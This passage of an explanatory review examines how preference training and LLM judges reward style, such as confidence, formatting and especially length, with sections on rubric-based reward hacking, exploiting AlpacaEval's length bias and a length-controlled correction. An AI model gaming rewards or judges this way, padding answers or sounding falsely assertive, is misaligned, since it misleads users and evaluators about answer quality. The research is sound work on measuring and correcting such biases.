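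The judges were also poor at recognizing substance. They gave the better of two versions a higher score only 50.4% of the time, with ties counting as failures. A judge that gives every idea the same score has no style sensitivity, so low sensitivity alone does not show that a judge is useful. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this in one setting, where its style sensitivity was only 0.078 but it never scored the better version higher. The small general-purpose model Qwen3.5-4B was much more useful in another setting despite a sensitivity of 0.780, because it recognized the better version 86% of the time.

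### What calibration means

Expressed confidence is different from bold text because it can be right or wrong. Someone is *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it claims to be 90% sure and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it claims to be 60% sure and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

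(60/100) × |0.90 − 0.75| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

A perfectly calibrated model scores zero, but that doesn't necessarily make its confidence useful. This model got 69 of 100 answers right, so it could score zero by claiming to be 69% sure of every answer, which wouldn't help a reader decide which ones to check. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a random correct answer comes with more confidence than a random wrong one, which would be 50% if the model assigned confidence at random.

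Models' explanations usually convey less about whether their answers are correct than the probabilities they assign to those answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well these probabilities, and the judgments of people who read the models' ordinary explanations, separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The probabilities from three models scored 75% to 78%, while people's judgments scored only 59% to 60%.

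Hedges were more useful than longer explanations, which had only raised people's trust. Participants trusted an answer least when the model said it was not sure, more when it was "somewhat sure" and most when it was "sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. Hedging is therefore a matter of style that also informs readers, provided that the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, however, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one.

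### How assertiveness hides errors

Preference training could teach a model to hedge at the right moments if raters rewarded it for doing so, but they would have to notice when a confident answer is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters notice this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides with instructions to be cautious, instructions to be assertive, or no instruction about tone. Crowd workers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

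| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowd workers reported the fewest in them. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five styles, and knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which helped their accuracy because they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

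Assertiveness also correlated with raters' perception of overall quality (0.68). Better answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that an assertive tone makes raters prefer an answer. The cautious instruction also raised the share of answers in which the model refused a reasonable request, from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes these refusals. A rater who marks down cautious answers may sometimes be objecting to unhelpfulness.

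Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on such preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of perceived quality, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of LLMs' overconfidence in reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher confidence score. They did so even for answers that people had rejected, although a model should ideally express doubt when it gives a bad answer. Preference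 data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had probably carried over a general preference for confident language.

Language models trained on preferences showed the same tendency. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. Models without preference training gave a range of scores, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

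Leng and colleagues conclude that this made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama 3's calibration error in nine of twelve tests and slightly raised Mistral 7B's in most. On math problems that Llama 3 solved step by step, the error fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its error, which gives 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. In that case, the error fell because the model was right more often, and its near-certainty was still no more informative to users than before.

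Leng and colleagues tested two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. If r is 1.5, the final reward is 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. If r is 0.5, the final reward is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

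On the common-sense questions, this repair cut Llama 3's calibration error from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, with almost the same accuracy. It lowered the model's overall confidence to match its accuracy, but discrimination stayed at 58%, so users would still have had little help in telling which answers were wrong.

### Features that travel together

Style features rarely change alone. A warm opening adds a sentence, and headers and lists often come with longer answers. A hedge also adds words, so it benefits from raters' preference for longer answers, but it suffers from their preference for confident-sounding ones.

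This creates a problem for any correction that targets a single feature. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 to an answer's score for each extra word and subtracts 0.3 for sounding unsure. A ten-word hedge changes the score by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which gives the hedged answer a 47.5% chance of beating the same answer without the hedge. If a developer removes the reward for length, the hedge lowers the score by the full 0.3 and that chance falls to 42.6%. The correction works as intended on length, but it also strengthens the incentive to hide uncertainty. At least one training experiment has reduced length and increased overconfidence in this way.

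Caution can also make an answer shorter. The hedge in the example adds length, but the cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study were shorter overall because caution led the models to say less. A correction fitted to one kind of caution could have the opposite effect on the other.

Similar side effects have appeared with formatting. The OffsetBias reward model, a version of FsfairX with extra training against several other biases, has a stronger preference for lists than the original (84.0% against 68.5%). Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on examples that penalized each of their five features. This reduced disagreement with people about jargon and vagueness, but slightly increased it for lists, where the reward models had already matched human preferences.

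Shinoda and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much FsfairX's scores rise with length and subtracts that amount. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer was the plainer one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when it was the more elaborate one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

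Correcting several features together can work better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to separate formatting from quality, which reduced its preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Arena has also tried adding emojis and sentiment to its regression. But developers have to identify each feature in advance and find a way to measure it, and expressed confidence is much harder to measure than bold text.

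## How training on preferences makes answers longer

Style features are correlated, so training can change one that nobody rewards. Answers can get longer because better answers happen to be longer, or because length itself raises the reward. A simple mathematical model separates these two effects and shows how a mild preference among raters can lead to a large change in length.

### Correlated response

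Suppose every answer has two measurable traits, quality and length. When the starting model answers the same prompt many times, both traits follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and a matrix S holds their variances and covariance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the traits, with the weights in a vector w.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. For a single trait x, in standard deviations from its starting average, the starting probability is proportional to e^(−x²/2) and the reward is wx. Multiplying the two gives

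e^(−x²/2) × e^(wx/β) = constant × e^(−(x − w/β)²/2)

This is the same bell curve, moved by w/β. The algebra works the same way with several traits, whose averages move by

change in averages = Sw/β

while their variances and covariances stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues use this result in their proofs and warn that it is not an empirical model of RLHF. Real lengths don't follow a bell curve, real rewards aren't linear, and training stops short of the optimum. The formula is still useful for seeing which way a trait should move and why.

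Quality and length might have a correlation of 0.4 in the starting model's answers. With both measured in standard deviations and β set to 1, rewarding quality alone, with a weight of 1, raises quality by 1 and length by 0.4. Length rises even though it isn't rewarded, because the starting model's better answers tended to be longer and the trained model writes more answers like them. This is called a *correlated response*, and it isn't a fault in itself.

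With a direct weight of 0.3 on length as well, length rises by 0.4 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, and quality rises by 1.12, slightly more than before. The policy also drifts further from the starting model. The KL divergence, which in this setting equals half of w·Sw/β², grows from 0.5 to 0.665, so the larger quality gain doesn't show that the extra weight is harmless or helpful. Raising β until the KL divergence is back at 0.5 gives a fairer comparison.

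| Reward | Change in quality | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Quality + 0.3 × length | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Quality + 0.3 × length, same drift as the first row | 0.97 | 0.61 |

For the same drift, rewarding length directly makes answers lengthen about one and a half times as much and leaves quality slightly lower. The difference in quality is small because length is a fairly good proxy for quality in this example, so a test of quality alone would barely detect the problem.

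A weight of 0.3 is a mild preference. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, a rater with this preference picks the longer one 57% of the time. But the formula divides the weight by β, so with β = 0.1, this preference alone increases the average length by three standard deviations. A typical answer from the trained model would then be longer than 99.9% of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so training on two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce answers of different lengths.

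### Selection among a few candidates

The idea comes from quantitative genetics, the study of how traits such as size and yield respond to breeding. Dairy farmers who selected cows for milk yield also got less fertile cows, because the two traits are genetically correlated. Sw/β has the same form as the biologist Russell Lande's 1979 equation for the response to selection, which multiplies a matrix of genetic covariances by a vector of selection pressures, one for each trait.

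Breeders also have a formula for choosing the best of a limited number of candidates, and it carries over to best-of-n sampling:

change in length = i × r × σ

Here r is the correlation between length and the trait under selection, and σ is the standard deviation of length. The *selection intensity* i is how far the winner exceeds the average on the selected trait, in standard deviations. It is about 1.03 for the best of 4 candidates, 1.77 for the best of 16 and 2.51 for the best of 100. The breeders' version also includes heritability, because a calf inherits only part of its mother's advantage. Best-of-n doesn't need that term because the user receives the winning answer itself.

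If quality and length have a correlation of 0.4, picking the best of 16 answers by quality alone raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations and length by 1.77 × 0.4 = 0.71 standard deviations. If the reward also gives length a weight of 0.3, its correlation with length rises to 0.61, and the chosen answers are 1.07 standard deviations longer. Their quality gain falls to 1.72.

A single round of best-of-n has a limited effect because selection intensity grows slowly with the number of samples. Repeated training doesn't have this limit. If each round starts from the previous round's model and reaches its optimum, every round adds another Sw/β, much as the gains from selective breeding add up over generations.

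### A reward made only of length

Researchers had known since at least 2020 that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters by PPO on three public datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged answers to open-ended questions.
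- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies written by a language model, where the rejected reply came from a prompt with an added instruction such as to be unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
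| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Much of the amplification happens before reinforcement learning starts. On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human labels only 55.7% of the time. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

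To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models separated the two answers in each training pair. On most pairs, the models never became confident in either direction. The preferred answer was mostly the longer one in pairs they got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs they got confidently wrong. Length seems to be an easy feature that a reward model relies on when it can't learn what else the raters cared about. The WebGPT reward model had not learned much else, since it predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices.

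The last row of the table comes from sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is shaky because the trained model's answers on WebGPT and Stack had little overlap in length with the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together on WebGPT, and found within-bucket shares of the gain of 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share is higher partly because its answers began close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. The method also counts useful additions as length, because adding a fact makes an answer longer.

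Singhal and colleagues then threw out the learned reward and trained on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

If the target is 156 tokens, an answer of that length gets a reward of 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens get 0.5. The reward does not depend on the content. A panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the results by judging answers to 500 prompts per dataset.

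| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The simulated annotators may favor length themselves, but the bottom row of the table suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and the answers trained on length averaged 118, yet the longer ones did worse. The same happened on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the length reward produced even longer answers on these two datasets, with lower win rates. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other odd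 text, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, training for length did improve the answers somewhat, and the problem is that the learned reward added so little beyond that.

The sample answers fit both readings. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model answered paper cups and plastic cups. After ordinary PPO, the model correctly answered iron nails and aluminum nails, then added a long and partly muddled explanation. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model wrote one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a paragraph, suggesting among other things that some people may choose to stay in the same position while asleep.

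Two models can also have equal win rates against a common opponent but differ when compared directly. The first version of *A Long Way to Go* compared the model trained on length with the one trained on the learned reward. The length-trained model won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack, so the learned reward did contribute something beyond length on technical questions.

These experiments also give a rough test of the formula, which predicts that tripling the KL penalty should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than predicted, but on Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly from 35 to 38. The formula clearly can't predict how much length will change, but it does better at predicting the direction. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgments of which answer was less harmful,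 and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO on that reward did not make answers longer.

The results apply most directly to small models trained for helpfulness on noisy public data. According to the first version of the paper, they may not hold for larger closed models, and Meta had collected far more extensive preference data for Llama 2. A reward model that can recognize good content relies less on length. Making the reward model larger is not enough, since one with 13 billion parameters was only marginally more accurate on the same data. The study therefore supports the claim that reward models rely mainly on length when the preference data teach them little else. It doesn't show how much of any commercial model's improvement came from length.

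### Longer answers without a separate reward model

DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new answers, so it might seem safer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant and Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries.

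The preferred answers in these datasets are barely longer than the rejected ones. In the conversations, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. In the summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the training data, and many were longer than almost any of them. Lower values of β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

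Most of the growth came early, with answers on the conversations nearly doubling in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers longer still and moved the model further from its starting point, but did not raise the win rate again. Park and colleagues infer that DPO learns length first because it is easy to learn, and then fails to learn subtler features. Penalizing length during training supported this reading, because the win rate then kept improving.

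Park and colleagues also looked at the reward implied by DPO, which is β times the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities after and before training. On the answers in the training data, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance, a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68. They conclude that the bias appears when the model writes answers unlike those in its training data, where no rater has marked an answer as too long.

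Part of that correlation is probably arithmetic, though. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and when the trained model writes the answer, each term is positive on average because the model tends to choose tokens that training made more likely. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even if training never favored length, so the doubling in length is stronger evidence than the correlation.

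How much DPO lengthens answers depends heavily on the data. In Singhal and colleagues' DPO runs, answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO made them longer in all three cases. Park and colleagues tested one size of model on two fairly small datasets, and they say it is unclear how the effect changes with scale. The two studies make it likely that ordinary DPO lengthens answers when the preferred answers in the training data are slightly longer, but they don't support a fixed factor such as two.

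### Pairs labeled by model size

The preferred answers in a preference dataset can tend to be longer even if no rater favors length. Some developers now label pairs of answers without a judge. They take one answer from a large model and one from a smaller model of the same family, and label the large model's answer as preferred. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, used this method alongside judged pairs.

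In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues measured what else such labels reflect. They started from a dataset of answers written by many models and ranked by an LLM judge, then kept the prompts and had different pairs of models write new answers.

| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | Preferred answer longer | Median difference (characters) |
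|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

The judged dataset has about the same slight imbalance as WebGPT. The imbalance is far larger in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where a model could match more than 80% of the labels by learning only to prefer the longer answer.

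Curci and colleagues prove a simple formula for how well a yes-or-no feature, such as the use of bullet points, gives away the label:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p − q|

Here p is the share of the large model's answers that have the feature, and q is the share of the small model's. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, choosing the answer with bullet points picks the preferred answer 75% of the time, with ties decided by coin flip. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut, because the two rates stay the same. Drawing answers from many models can weaken it, because the model that uses more bullet points then sometimes writes the losing answer.

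Training on the original dataset raised a small OLMo2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average. During training, models learned to separate preferred from rejected answers much more accurately on the single-pair data than on the original data, but without a matching gain on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning a shortcut.

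But length can't be the whole problem, because the OLMo2 pairs had no bias towards longer answers and also gave disappointing results. A simple classifier that saw only the formatting in answers to math problems, such as bold text and number signs, separated the two models' answers well for one of these pairs and perfectly for another pair of models.

Curci and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, which reduces the incentive to write more. They measured benchmark scores but not the length of the trained models' answers. Their study therefore shows a strong length shortcut in some datasets, but not how much longer a model trained on them would write. The 81% figure is for Qwen pairs, and the OLMo2 rows show that it can't be generalized to preference data as a whole.

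### Checklists can reward length too

A newer approach replaces the overall preference with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This seems like a good defense against length bias, because the verifier has to find specific content rather than judge by general impression.

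Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubric-based rewards on medical and scientific questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

The rubrics explain why this could happen. Criteria that reward specific content, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of the first kind and one that says the answer must contain no false statements, all with equal weight. Each additional sentence might meet another criterion and add 0.1 to the score. The first false statement lowers the score by 0.1, and any others have no effect.

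As training went on, the model met more of the criteria for including content (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, length had a correlation of 0.525 with meeting the inclusion criteria and essentially none with meeting the avoidance criteria. Longer answers also contained more incorrect claims, but answers that met more inclusion criteria did not tend to have a higher share of incorrect claims, so the model apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

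Three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared answers from before and after training on the medical questions. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't have it. On a 1-to-7 scale, their ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

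These judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have rated the long answers higher. A careless verifier does not explain the result, because this run used an accurate one and the judges with the rubric agreed that the trained model met more of the criteria. The criteria left out much of what makes an answer good. With a weaker verifier, overall quality fell about twice as much.

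The longer style also carried over to HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. However, the three judges rated overall quality slightly lower when they graded without the rubric. Near the end of training, the score had stopped rising, but answers were still getting a little longer.

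Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their evidence on length is correlational. They did not retrain the model with more weight on errors, which would directly test their explanation. The finding is most likely to apply to other rubrics that mostly list things to include. Such rubrics seem to be common, since 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench is on things to include.

Reinforcement learning can shorten or lengthen answers, depending on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that an audio reasoning model's responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO. With a rubric-based reward and no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable.

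## Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A model that has learned to write long answers has an advantage on any benchmark whose judge favors them. Length-controlled AlpacaEval is an attempt to remove that advantage from the score afterwards, without changing the model or the judge. It uses a small regression, so its assumptions are easy to see.

### A development tool that became a leaderboard

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five older test sets and are mostly simple requests in English. The first version, from 2023, compared each model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The project's *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI lists a 95.3% win rate for GPT-4 itself in that version, which left little room for better models to score higher. In January 2024, version 2 switched to GPT-4 Turbo as both the comparison model and the judge. A full run took less than three minutes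 and cost less than $10.

The developers knew early on that the judge favored long answers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the first version's judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, and crowd workers did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of crowd workers in 62.2% of cases, almost as often as a single worker matched the others (65.7%). Dubois and colleagues write that AlpacaEval did not originally control for length because people showed similar biases.

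That was reasonable for a tool that helps a team check its own work. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, however, developers could climb it by making answers longer, whether they meant to or not. Dubois and colleagues think human raters would probably have been harder to exploit this way.

### The correction step by step

The length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval's default score since March 2024, estimates how often a model would beat the reference if their answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, one of the ways a model affects the judge's choice, and estimate the effect that remains when length is held equal.

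They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds(model beats reference) = θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × h

The model term, θ, is the difference in strength between the model and the reference, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. Tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and two give 0.96, so further length adds almost nothing to the term. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this model.

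The last term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the reference model. Here h is a difficulty value for each prompt, and ψ measures how much that difficulty matters for the model under test. The term makes the other estimates more precise, because differences between prompts would otherwise count as noise in the regression.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty values from all the models together and then keep them fixed. They fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

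The second step is to delete the length term, calculate the chance of winning on every prompt from what remains, and average the results.

Suppose a model has θ = −0.5, φ = 1 and ψ = 0.5, and that s is 800 characters. Three prompts with difficulty values of 1, 0 and −1 might then give these results:

| Length difference (characters) | Length term | Prompt term | Chance of winning with length term | Chance without it |
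|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1,600 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| +800 | 0.76 | 0 | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| −400 | −0.46 | −0.5 | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Average | | | 49.2% | 38.2% |

On the first prompt, the log-odds are −0.5 + 0.96 + 0.5 = 0.96 with the length term and 0 without it. The model looks about as good as the reference before correction but loses more than three times in five afterwards. In the third row, the correction raises the log-odds because the model's answer was shorter.

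### Why the formula has this shape

Dubois and colleagues wanted the corrected score to remain a win rate. It should lie between 0% and 100% and equal 50% when a model faces itself, and the scores before and after two models swap places should add up to 100%. The logistic function keeps the score between 0% and 100%. When a model faces itself, θ, d and ψ are all zero, so the log-odds are zero and the chance of winning is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). This reverses the sign of the log-odds, so a 70% chance becomes 30%.

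Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by a function of length, generally lack these properties. The regression can also predict the result of comparing any two models on the leaderboard, even though the judge compared each only with GPT-4 Turbo.

A developer could still try to exploit the correction by cutting all of a model's answers down to a few characters, except for those that are especially good and about as long as the reference. The model then loses whenever its answer is short. A plain regression attributes these losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This lowered the corrected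 rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw rate.

### Tests of the correction

The most direct test is to tell the same model to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Model | Score | Brief | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
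| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

After the length correction, asking for detail raises GPT-4 Turbo's score by 1.6 points instead of 14.3, and asking for brevity lowers it by 8.1 points instead of 27.1. Some of the remaining drop may be deserved, since brief answers can leave out useful things. Dubois and colleagues found that the variation across the three instructions, relative to the models' average scores, fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement is less even in percentage points. The older GPT-4's scores are higher overall after correction, but they still span 12.2 points, only slightly less than the 13.8 before.

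Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the Spearman correlation, a measure of how well two rankings agree, from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so removing the effect of length could easily have lowered the agreement. The increase suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had rewarded length more than the voters did, at least for the models then on the leaderboard.

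Two other corrections did worse overall. One averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer and one for prompts where it was shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the length difference.

| Score | Correlation with Arena | Variation between brief and detailed | Gain from cutting answers short (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
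| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Averaged over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |

The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. These are some of the models that moved in March 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers averaged 2,049 characters:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
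|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, DPO and best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | down 12 |

With length controlled, proprietary models mostly rose in the rankings, and the models that fell most were open ones trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. It doesn't prove that anyone did so on purpose, since preference training can lengthen answers by itself. One open model, Qwen1.5-72B, gave fairly short answers and gained five places.

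The better agreement with Arena has not lasted. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with 23 models, most of them newer. The correlation with Arena's ordinary ranking was 0.839 for the raw win rate and 0.815 for the corrected one. With Arena's style-controlled ranking, the correlations were 0.761 and 0.746. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, had the highest corrected win rate of the 23, but eight of the others ranked above it on Arena. The correction still helped when they averaged each AlpacaEval ranking with one from IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. The average that used the corrected ranking agreed better with style-controlled Arena (0.925 against 0.891).

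### Comparing answers of similar length

A benchmark can compare each answer with one of about the same length instead of correcting the score afterwards. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, where they treat an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy and which tends to grow with length.

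To test the split, they changed one part while trying to hold the other constant. Pasting GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times adds no information, and it lowered the win rate below 50%. Instructions to be biased, illogical or toxic also lowered the win rate, while information mass stayed similar. When they asked only for more or less detail, the win rate rose and fell with information mass. These results fit a judge that rewards length mainly for the information it adds, but they don't show that the two parts simply add up or that readers want all the information.

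The AdapAlpaca benchmark keeps AlpacaEval's prompts but has five reference answers for each, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. The first has up to 200 words, the second 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference in the same length range.

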